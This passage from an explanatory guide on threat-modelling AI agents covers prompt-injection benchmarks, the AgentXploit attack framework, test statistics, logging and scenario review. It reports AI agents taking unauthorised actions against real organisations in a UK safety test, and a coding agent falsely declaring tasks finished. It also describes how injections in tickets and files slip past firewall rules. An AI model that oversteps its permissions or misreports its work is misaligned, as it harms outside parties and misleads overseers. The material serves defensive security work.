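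The researchers built snapshots for ten agents, each with three levels of defence: brief security instructions, more detailed instructions, and brief instructions plus a second check by the same model. They collected attacks through an online game in which players tried to break the agents, producing 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers tried the successful ones again on seven models and kept the 210 strongest. They then ran 21 attacks five times against each agent at each level, which gave 3,150 scored answers for each of 34 models.

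Most models resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering, although the smallest ones did worse. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Models that only their developers can run generally did better than models that anyone can download, but the comparison is uneven because developers often add safeguards around their own models. More capable models tended to be more secure, though the two most capable ranked 8th and 14th in security.

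All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use now. The best and worst models changed with the type of task, which is a more lasting result. A company should therefore look for a test that resembles its own scenario, or build a snapshot from one of its own emails, before relying on a model's overall score.

A snapshot covers only one step, and Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve the poisoned document. For attacks that need several model calls, they suggest a chain of snapshots, with the lowest score as a lower bound on the overall risk. For any one path, that figure is more likely to be too high. If an attack succeeds in 50% of first calls and in 40% of the second calls that follow, the lowest score is 40%, but the attack gets through both calls only 20% of the time. The researchers reason correctly that an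 attacker may have other routes to the same goal, but those routes need their own estimates.

### AgentXploit and the auditor's advantage

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents to test a longer part of the sequence. The Analyzer reads a system's source code and looks for paths from something an attacker can control, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It records each candidate path and the conditions it requires. The Exploiter then tries these paths on an isolated running copy of the system, using only the interface an attacker would have.

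A separate program, rather than the agents themselves, checks whether the harm occurred. This is a sensible precaution because OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which the researchers ran for comparison, declared itself finished without having succeeded in 92 of 216 runs.

The AgentXploit evaluation used 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects. In the first run, the Analyzer found 52 of the paths, and the Exploiter got 43 of those to work. Over three runs, AgentXploit succeeded from start to finish 59.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for Codex with the same token budget.

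These figures don't include the Analyzer's false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked every candidate for only one project, which had five. Two were vulnerabilities of the kind they were looking for, one was a different security problem, and two were mistakes. Five candidates are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the mistakes are a good reason to treat a path found in code as an argument from design until somebody has run it.

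A failed test is weaker evidence of safety than a successful test is of a vulnerability. The researchers had a working attack for each of the 72 vulnerabilities, but AgentXploit failed to confirm 29 of them in the first run, so a company that took each failure as proof of safety would have missed 29 real vulnerabilities.

The auditor also has advantages that most outsiders lack, including the source code, the configuration and a trace of what the system did after each attempt. Because the final attack goes through the outsider's interface, a success shows that an outsider could carry out the same attack, but not how likely one is to find it.

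The size of this advantage varies. Anyone can read an open-source project's code, but not a particular company's settings. In a separate test on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which the entry points are already known, the Exploiter succeeded 79.2% of the time when it could see the target's responses and traces, and 69.1% when it learned only whether each attempt had worked. The fraud gang would be closer to the second case, since it can see only whether any invoices arrive. The Exploiter also had up to 50 attempts at each task, which might be more than the gang could make before someone blocked it.

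### How to read a test rate

Suppose the company sends 100 independent test emails to the accounts assistant, and the assistant obeys none of them. The true rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no successes is

0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048, or about 5%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3%. It can't rule out 1%, because at that rate more than a third of such tests would also end without a success. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* trials without a success is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such trials. A 3% rate would be far from safe, because the gang would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

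Sending one email 100 times is a much narrower test than sending 100 different emails. The confidence intervals that Bazinska and colleagues report are limited in the same way, because they account for variation in a model's answers to the chosen attacks but not for the chance that other attacks would work better. Scores depended heavily on which attacks were used. The attacks that the researchers planned to publish scored 0.18 on average, while the 210 strongest, which they withheld, scored 0.56, so a tester with only the published attacks could make the same models look three times as safe.

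Rates above zero also need an uncertainty range. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a July 2026 test in which AI agents attempted a security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The observed rate is 8.2%, and a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of 4.5% to 14.4%.

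That range assumes the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate. But the test used seven models, and nearly all the unauthorised actions came from one of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
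| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The combined rate is far too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used things that earlier agents had left behind, so the real uncertainty is wider than any of these ranges.

The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A scenario about an ordinary office assistant could cite the test as evidence that agents can do this, but shouldn't reuse the 8.2% figure.

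### Why test results expire

A test rate applies to one combination of model, settings, prompt and tools. In the snapshot study, switching on reasoning changed the same model's score. A new tool can matter even if attacks succeed no more often than before, because each success may do more damage or open another way to send data out.

The company may not know that the model has changed. Liang and colleagues point out that the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can change it. The new version might be safer or less safe, so the old rate could be too high or too low.

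Judgements about risk can become outdated in the same way. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as the models improved.

A test entry should include the date, the model version and settings, the prompt, the tools, the attacks and the number of trials. The company also needs to know when to repeat the test. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems in use, recommends logging every change to the model, its prompts and its safeguards. The company could use those log entries as its signal to test again.

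### Would anyone notice?

A successful attack may go unnoticed. Liang and colleagues checked seven successful attacks against ten standard firewall rules. Four triggered at least one rule. The other three, including a prompt injection hidden in a file, triggered none. The system handled three ordinary requests correctly before and after each attack, so staff watching for malfunctions would have seen nothing wrong. Seven attacks are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

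In the July test, the unauthorised activity began on the 25th, but AISI didn't notice it until the 28th, when the security team's general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched the transcripts of all the runs and found the 19 separate actions. Without the transcripts, AISI might never have learned how much had happened.

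According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic also reviewed records of 141,006 of its past cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The incidents depended on a faulty test environment that most of the runs may not have shared, so three in 141,006 is not a useful failure rate.

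Records mainly help people find out what happened, and by then the harm may be done. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this point about the AISI incident in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* and also called for real-time oversight. The detection entry should therefore name the alert, who receives it and how long that person needs to respond. An alert about sent mail would come too late to stop the first invoice from being stolen, but it could prevent the next theft.

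The company can test detection and feasibility together. When staff send test emails to the copy of the assistant, they can also check whether the alert goes off and whether the person on duty, who doesn't know about the test, responds. The same confidence limits apply, so if that person notices all 20 successful test attacks, the true share of missed attacks could still be as high as 14%.

### Records that connect an input to an action

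Ordinary logs often show what an agent did but not which text led it to act. Five records would let the booking company trace the deleted reservations to the dishonest customer.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would reveal in the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each document | Who supplied it, and when it entered the context window | The claim that the rival was closing came from another customer's ticket |
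| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, the time and the result | Which reservations the bookings agent deleted |
| Identity used | The account that made the call, and the person it was acting for | The agent used its own account, and the rival had requested nothing |
| Memory writes | The writer, the source, the time and the content | The support agent saved the false note after reading the ticket |
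| Approvals | Whether a person approved the action, who it was and what they saw | Nobody approved the deletion |

OWASP recommends logging tool calls, identities, approvals and memory writes in much this way, along with the model version. It also recommends an identifier that links every step of a task, even when several agents take part. Without one, the company could have all five records and still be unable to prove that the ticket led to the deletion.

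The agent must not be able to change the records. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent could get it to erase them, like the insider who asked a patching agent to clear the firewall logs. OWASP therefore recommends storage that the agent can't modify and that reveals any tampering.

Companies can also keep the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This may help investigators understand a strange decision, but OWASP warns that the reasoning is only model output and may not match the model's internal computation. Investigators should rely on the tool calls to establish what the agent did.

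### The privacy cost of keeping records

A full log of the accounts assistant would duplicate the data that the company is trying to protect, including suppliers' bank details, customers' complaints and anything private that staff typed. A thief who could read the log wouldn't need to attack the assistant. Liang and colleagues found that one open-source project, GPT Academic, stored users' conversations in plain text, including keys to other services. The approval records also show how each clerk works, so managers could use them to monitor staff.

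The company can reduce this drawback by storing less. OWASP allows summaries or *hashes* in place of a tool call's full arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data. If the company still has an invoice, it can use the hash to check whether the assistant sent that exact file. But nobody can read an unknown message from its hash, so investigators might know that the assistant sent something without knowing what it was. Hashes also give little protection to short, predictable data such as telephone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

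Deleting records early can prevent a company from discovering an attack. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in 54 days after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found it through those logs. Removing names from records can also cause problems. It left OpenAI unable to notify the owners of the leaked images.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the times, accounts, tools and linking identifiers for longer than the full text, and to limit who can read the text. When an incident begins, the company should suspend automatic deletion. The scenario should include how long the company keeps each kind of record, because a theft discovered after the records are deleted may be impossible to trace.

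## How does a reviewer check that a scenario is complete?

Once the author has stated how long the company keeps each kind of record, every part of the scenario has an entry. Somebody else should review the scenario before the company ranks it against others, because authors easily overlook gaps they can fill from their own knowledge.

Reviewers have no agreed standard for completeness. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done", so people have to validate the threats they find, which slows the work. The questions below are one possible definition of done for a single scenario.

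| Part | Question | An entry that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Does it name who starts the scenario and what they want? | "Attackers" |
| Access | Does it state what the actor knows, can reach and can do at the start, and how often they can try? | "External" |
| Entry surface | Could a tester put a harmless input into the same channel? | "The model" |
| Sequence | Does it list the steps in order, from entry to loss, with the conditions for each? | "The attacker compromises the agent" |
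| Boundary | Does it name a limit that the attack crosses, and what enforces that limit, if anything? | "Our security perimeter" |
| Asset | Does it name something that its owner would miss or have to repair? | "The server" |
| Consequence | Does it state who bears the loss, for how long, and a range for its size? | "Reputational damage: high" |
| Controls | Does each control have a step, a status and an owner? | "We use guardrails" |
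| Evidence | Does it give grounds for each step, and name the record or alert that would reveal the attack? | "Tested; logging: yes" |
| Recovery | Does it state who ends the actor's hold, who repairs the damage and how they confirm it? | "Follow the incident plan" |

A reviewer judges a scenario either complete or incomplete. If reviewers gave marks out of ten, a scenario could score well for describing the attacker's steps in detail even if it didn't name the asset at risk, and the company would then be ranking a loss that nobody had identified.

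In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti list three qualities of a useful description: it identifies a design flaw and proposes a remedy, it gives reasons why the threat matters, and it fits the system under review. Fit is the quickest to check. If an entry would be equally true of another company's agent, it probably needs more work.

### Do the parts fit together?

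A form can pass all ten questions and still describe an attack that couldn't happen, so the reviewer also has to compare its entries with each other.

1. The actor's access must be enough to use the entry surface. If a stranger attacks a hospital's internal records agent by asking it questions, the author has to explain how the stranger got a staff login.
2. Each step must supply what the next one needs, unless the actor's access or a fact about the system already does. A scenario copied from the public accounts of the Binance theft would fail here, because they don't explain how the attackers got from an internal AI tool to the wallet developers' computers.
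3. The path must cross the stated boundary and reach the stated asset. If the asset is the accuracy of a quarterly report, the boundary between the company and the internet may be the wrong one, since an attack can falsify the figures without sending anything out.
4. Every control must act on a step that the scenario contains. A nightly memory reset, for example, doesn't belong in the accounts inbox scenario.
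5. Recovery must address the loss that the scenario describes. If the loss is stolen invoices, for example, "restore the backup" fails.

Reading the scenario backwards helps. The reviewer starts at the loss, asks what must have been true just before it, and repeats the question for each earlier step until they reach the actor's initial access. Missing steps are harder to spot when reading forwards, because a plausible story makes them easy to overlook.

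### When is "unknown" an acceptable answer?

The Department of Energy accepts that some elements of a scenario "may not be knowable". The actor in an EchoLeak scenario is one example. A reviewer who rejected every gap would encourage authors to invent answers.

A reviewer can accept an unknown if the author labels it as unknown, gives it an owner and says what would resolve it. For example, the author could write, "Unknown: whether the search tool returns other hotels' records. Owner: the search engineer. To resolve: file a test ticket from a dummy account." If the field is empty, the reviewer can't tell whether the answer is unknown or the author forgot to fill it in.

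Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, observe that assumptions made during threat modelling usually stay implicit, although they contain important knowledge about a system's design. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) treats validation as a way to make safety assumptions explicit and expose them to evidence that could change the current judgement. This is a good standard for the "to resolve" part of the entry. "Monitor the situation" would fail because it doesn't specify an observation that would settle the question.

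Some unknowns can't be tested. For example, nobody can find out today which gang will attack next year, but the author can name an event that would reopen the question, such as a government agency's warning about a gang that targets hotels.

An author could satisfy the rule by labeling all ten parts unknown, so the sequence and the asset should always be filled in, even if only with an assumption. Without them, the reviewer can't tell what the other unknowns refer to.

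### Repairing a one-sentence draft

Suppose a manager at the booking company submits this draft: "Attackers could use prompt injection to steal data from our support assistant."

The draft names a system and a class of attack, but it fails all ten questions. "Attackers" could be anyone from a teenager to a state espionage service, and the draft doesn't include what they know or where they get in. Prompt injection is at most one step of the sequence. "Data" could mean guest lists, hotels' bank details or the assistant's own instructions, and the manager hasn't considered who would suffer if it leaked. The draft also omits the boundary, controls, evidence and recovery.

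The reviewer sends it back with the ten questions, and the manager fills in the form without consulting anybody. The table compares this second draft with the version the company finally accepted. All the details are invented.

| Part | Second draft | Repaired scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A fraud gang that wants guests' details | The owner of a hotel that uses the booking software, who wants to win over a rival's guests |
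| Access | No account; knows the company's website; unlimited attempts | A customer account; the rival's name; 20 tickets a day; sees every reply |
| Entry surface | A support ticket | The free text of a support ticket |
| Sequence | (1) The gang files a ticket, which needs the ticket form. (2) The assistant obeys it, which needs the ticket in its context window. (3) The assistant emails the guest list, which needs the list. | (1) The owner files a ticket, which needs an account. (2) The model accepts a request for the rival's records, which needs the ticket in its context window. (3) The search tool returns the records, which needs a search that checks only the assistant's account. (4) The assistant copies guests' details into its reply, which needs the records. (5) The mail tool sends the reply, which needs five guests or fewer, or a manager's approval. |
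| Boundary | The company's firewall, which blocks unauthorised traffic | The line between one hotel's records and another's, which nothing enforces at present |
| Asset | The reservations database | The rival's guest list, with names, email addresses and dates of stay |
| Consequence | The company spends $20,000 to $50,000 over three months on rebuilding the database | The rival loses 10 to 40 summer bookings, worth $4,000 to $16,000; its guests may receive fraudulent messages for years; the company pays for the investigation |
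| Controls | The mail tool holds messages to new addresses for approval (step 3; running; head of support) | The search tool returns only the records of the hotel that filed the ticket (step 3; planned; search engineer). The mail tool holds replies with more than five guests' details (step 5; running; head of support). |
| Evidence | Similar assistants have obeyed such tickets, and the settings allow steps 1 and 3; the mail log would show the reply | The settings confirm steps 1, 3 and 5. In tests, the model obeyed 6 of 100 tickets and then copied the details each time. An alert reports held replies, but smaller ones raise no alert. Unknown: whether anyone reads the alert at weekends (owner: head of support; to resolve: a test on a Saturday). |
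| Recovery | The database team restores last night's backup and checks it | The head of support suspends the assistant and the owner's account. The search engineer corrects the search and repeats the test tickets. Staff look for other hotels' guests in past replies, then warn the rival and the guests. |

Each entry in the second draft looks reasonable by itself, but the draft fails all five checks between the parts. Only customers can file tickets, and the gang has no account. Step 3 needs the guest list, but no earlier step obtains it. Tickets and replies pass through the firewall as normal traffic, so the attack breaks no rule there, and it could reach only the records the search tool returns, not the whole database. The approval rule would never apply, because the assistant replies to an address it already has. The recovery plan restores the database, although no data is missing from it.

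The reviewer repairs the draft by talking to two people who know the system. The head of support mentions that hotels sometimes accuse each other of poaching guests, which suggests a more likely actor. The search engineer explains that the search tool checks the assistant's account, not the customer's. This is the most important fact in the repaired scenario, and the manager could not have found it by rereading the form.

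The reviewer then compares the limit of five guests per ticket with the owner's 20 tickets a day. If the model obeys 6% of tickets, the owner gets about six guests a day (20 × 0.06 × 5) without exceeding the limit. If the owner finds wording that always works, the total rises to 100 a day. No alert goes off in either case. The 6% rate is also uncertain because 6 successes in 100 independent trials are consistent with any true rate from about 3% to 12%.

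The reviewer can still pass the scenario even though the assistant isn't safe. The scenario describes the assistant's weaknesses correctly, and the company can now compare them with its other problems.

### Who should review it, and how?

The Department of Energy advises a company to validate its threat profile, which is its collection of scenarios, more thoroughly when the profile influences more decisions. Its guide gives four examples of how to validate a profile, and each would suit the booking company.

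The company could compare the guest-list scenario with other sources, such as its risk register and official warnings, or ask independent experts to read it. It could also walk through a real task with the people who will use the scenario, such as preparing a quarterly risk report, to see whether it gives them what they need. It could try the scenario in an incident exercise, or test a new alert rule on old data. For example, applying a stricter limit to last year's replies would show how many legitimate messages the limit would have held.

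The guide allows people who helped develop the profile to review it. At least one reviewer should be new to it, though, because the author of the second draft knew what the draft was supposed to mean and could miss what it left out. The other reviewers should include somebody who runs the system and somebody who would have to deal with the victims.

An attacker could also use a finished scenario to find where the company is weak. The guide advises companies to limit who sees the sensitive details and consider a summary for wider use. For example, the booking company could warn hotels about poaching without revealing that replies with five guests raise no alert.

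Many teams use a broader question at this stage, "Did we do a good job?" It is the last of four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack developed for threat modelling. The first three cover what the team is working on, what could go wrong and what the team will do about it. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the last question began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. It now covers whether the work was effective and efficient.

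Shostack's colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement of principles, changed the question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees the value of this for beginners, who might otherwise aim at an arbitrary standard. But he thinks "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from long-term improvement.

For a single scenario, "good enough" is the more useful wording because the reviewer has to stop somewhere. The ten questions and five checks set a minimum, and the planned use determines how much further to go. For an AI agent, the answer will also include a rate because, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, people can give only statistical assurances about systems whose behaviour varies between trials.

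The team should also discuss how the work itself went. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack recommends that a team new to threat modelling spend as much time on this discussion as on the modelling. That would be excessive for a single scenario, but probably worthwhile for a company's first set.

### A complete scenario is not a complete set

A company can complete every scenario on its list and still suffer an attack that nobody listed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, deal with this problem in their definition of risk. They see a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet, with a scenario *s*<sub>i</sub>, its probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the resulting damage *x*<sub>i</sub>. The risk *R* is the whole set:

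*R* = {(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk with a curve that shows, for each amount of damage, the chance of losing at least that much. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats very different dangers as equal. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing $1 million both come to $100, but only the second could ruin a small company. To draw the curve, an analyst takes each amount of damage and adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios that would cause at least that much. The scenarios must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice.

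One criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear accidents, was that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so no finite analysis should be trusted. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the critic has a point and add a category, *s*<sub>N+1</sub>, for all unlisted scenarios. The analyst then has to estimate its probability from the available evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that no unlisted scenario has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list.

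They suggest using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much this is worth. Suppose the booking company starts by treating every yearly chance of an unlisted incident, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. After *n* years without one, the theorem gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. That is 10% after eight years but 33% after one, so a short clean record is weak evidence about a new AI agent.

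The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed an incident, which is doubtful for an attack that triggers no alert. The company also needs a figure for the damage, *x*<sub>N+1</sub>, and estimating the damage from an event that nobody has imagined is much harder than allowing for its probability.

Kaplan and Garrick add that an incomplete list of scenarios is no argument against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. This is correct, but the gaps may differ in size. A company comparing an AI agent with human clerks can draw on long experience of the clerks' mistakes but perhaps only a year of the agent's.

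The Department of Energy's guide suggests looking for gaps with a table that has the organisation's functions along the top and possible impacts down the side. In each cell, the team describes in a sentence or two how an attack could cause that impact in that function. In one of the guide's examples, ransomware stops a utility from paying an insurance premium, and its employees temporarily lose their health cover. A list of attack types is unlikely to have suggested this scenario. The team can also write "No scenario" in a cell, which at least shows that somebody considered that combination.

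The guide recommends developing only 10 to 12 scenarios in full, rather than a complete set, because each takes a lot of time. It recommends keeping the others for later.

For AI agents, Schneider adds a check against four features from an OWASP guide: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents. For example, if none of the booking company's scenarios involves one agent trusting another, the company has probably missed a threat like the deleted reservations.

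### How much do threat modellers miss?

People who look for threats can miss most of them without realising it. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students who applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students in 10 teams worked on a version without security controls, and in the third year, 16 students in four teams worked on a version with login and permission checks.

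The students had about 50 pages of documentation and a published catalogue of threats. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then compared this list with each team's report. They calculated *precision*, the share of reported threats that were correct, and *recall*, the share of applicable threats that the team found.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
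| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Teams in the first two years reported an average of 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. One team missed only 2 threats but reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

Many of the incorrect threats were so vague that the experts couldn't judge whether they would work. The ten questions should catch this kind of mistake, but they don't help with overlooked threats, which were far more common. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, and the teams that had more difficulty with the search tended to find more threats.

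These were students working on one system, and experienced professionals might do better. The recall figures also depend on the catalogue, because a threat that appears in neither the catalogue nor the reports would not count as missed. The true recall could therefore be lower.

The method also affects which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk at the start with one that leaves it until the end. The participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether the attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A company that compared the methods only by the total number of threats found could easily choose the wrong one.

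### Can AI tools fill the gaps?

The results so far depend heavily on how researchers define a missed threat. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool. They tested both on two applications deliberately built with 70 known vulnerabilities, and gave the tools diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list of vulnerabilities.

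ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The difference was clearest for the 10 flaws in a banking application's AI customer support, where ThreMoLIA covered all 10 and Microsoft's tool covered none. A company that reviewed its support assistant with Microsoft's tool alone might conclude that the assistant had no AI-specific problems.

The study measured recall but not precision, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. Adamov and colleagues reasonably reply that a threat can be valid even if it matches no known vulnerability, but someone still has to read the whole list. The figure of 65 also combines two configurations. On the banking application, which had 63 of the vulnerabilities, one configuration covered 54, the other covered 52, and together they covered 58.

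Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two applications that identify people by biometric data. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. Part of the explanation may be that deliberately vulnerable applications contain mostly well-known flaws, while experts also look for threats specific to one design.

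An AI tool can also find threats that are missing from the reference list. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats that weren't among the 745, although their output lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's analysis.

Sorting threats into the STRIDE categories was difficult for older models too. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), a case study of mobile networks, the best of five models was right 72% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but their answers may still depend on how the request is written. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that changes in wording, spacing or line breaks can affect how well a model classifies threats and whether its answer is valid.

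A company that uses such a tool should therefore run it several times with different wording and combine the results into a list of candidates. It can also ask the tool to apply the ten questions to a draft. But the checks between the parts need facts about the system, and the booking company's form left out the most important one, the search tool's settings. Without them, an AI reviewer could have accepted the second draft's step 3, as the manager did.

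## Can a detailed scenario mislead the people who rank it?

Once a company has checked its scenarios, it has to decide which to deal with first. Suppose a software company runs a public chatbot and an internal coding agent. Its risk register lists the chatbot's problem first, as "prompt injection", because that tops OWASP's list. The coding agent's problem is lower down, labelled "supply chain risk" because the agent reads outside code packages. The team then writes both as full scenarios and estimates what each could cost. The figures in this example are invented.

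| | Public chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Prompt injection | Supply chain risk |
| Rank by label | First | Fourth |
| Chance in a year | 30% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $6,000 | $100,000 |

The *expected loss* is the chance multiplied by the loss, which gives the average yearly loss over a very long time. By this measure the coding agent is about 17 times worse, but nobody could work that out from the labels. The chance depends on who can reach the agent, which steps they need and which controls they must get past. The loss depends on the asset, the consequence and how much recovery can restore.

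### When the ranges overlap

The table gives a single guess for each figure, which probably overstates how sure the team is. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess plus a low and a high value. The software company's estimates might look like this.

| Estimate | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: chance in a year | 15% | 30% | 60% |
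| Chatbot: loss | $5,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Coding agent: chance in a year | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Coding agent: loss | $1 million | $5 million | $25 million |

Multiplying the two low values and then the two high values gives an expected loss of $750 to $48,000 for the chatbot and $2,000 to $5 million for the coding agent. These ranges overlap, so the chatbot could still have the larger expected loss.

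The overlap makes the order look less certain than it is, because the chatbot comes first only if several estimates are wrong at once in directions that raise its rank. Murray and colleagues account for this with *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each estimate and calculates the result. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the four estimates are independent, and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. The chatbot would have the larger expected loss in only about 7% of draws. About half of the uncertainty comes from the 2% estimate for the coding agent, so the team should test that estimate before refining the others.

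Expected loss can also understate a rare disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. Suppose tests show that the coding agent's true chance of a $5 million loss is 0.1%. Its expected loss falls to $5,000, which is below the chatbot's. But if the company has $2 million in the bank, that loss would still close it.

Murray and colleagues recommend stating results as the chance of exceeding a given loss. They also describe a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The company could set a similar limit for losses above $2 million and apply it before comparing averages.

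### Does detail make a threat feel more likely?

Every uncertain condition in a sequence lowers the probability of the whole, but it can also make the story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the resulting error the *conjunction fallacy*. The rule that people break is simple. For any two events *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*B*),

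because every case in which both happen is also a case in which *B* happens.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

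In another experiment, closer to threat scenarios, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, more than three times as high. In a similar test, 245 students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

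Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. For some, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police. On average, the students who saw the motive ranked the murder as more likely than the others did.

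Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make them in ordinary work. But *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) notes that many later studies confirmed the effect in other situations. The experiment with the forecasters also resembles a ranking meeting, because nobody saw both versions. Managers who read about a jealous hotel owner stealing a rival's guest list don't usually see "somebody steals a guest list" beside it.

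The objection applies to some details more than others. In the repaired guest-list scenario, the jealous owner is an uncertain detail, since a fraud gang with a customer account could steal the same list. Specifying the owner makes the scenario narrower and therefore less probable. The search tool's failure to check which hotel is making the request is a known fact about the system. It is evidence that the attack would work, so readers should raise their estimate when the form includes it. But they could also mistakenly raise their estimate because of the owner's motive.

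Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both.

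The booking company can use both ideas. It should first ask, "Out of 100 companies with a support agent like ours, how many would have a customer's data stolen through it this year?" If the answer is five, the company can then ask how many of those five thefts would involve a rival hotel. Everyone answering can see that the second number can't be higher than five.

Estimating the group first also keeps a scenario from ranking too low because it was split into variants. Suppose the software company splits its coding-agent scenario into three variants with chances of 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.2%, and expected losses of $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000. A different scenario with an expected loss of $70,000 would then rank first, although the three variants together have an expected loss of $100,000. The company should rank variants as one scenario when they damage the same asset and the same controls would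 stop them.

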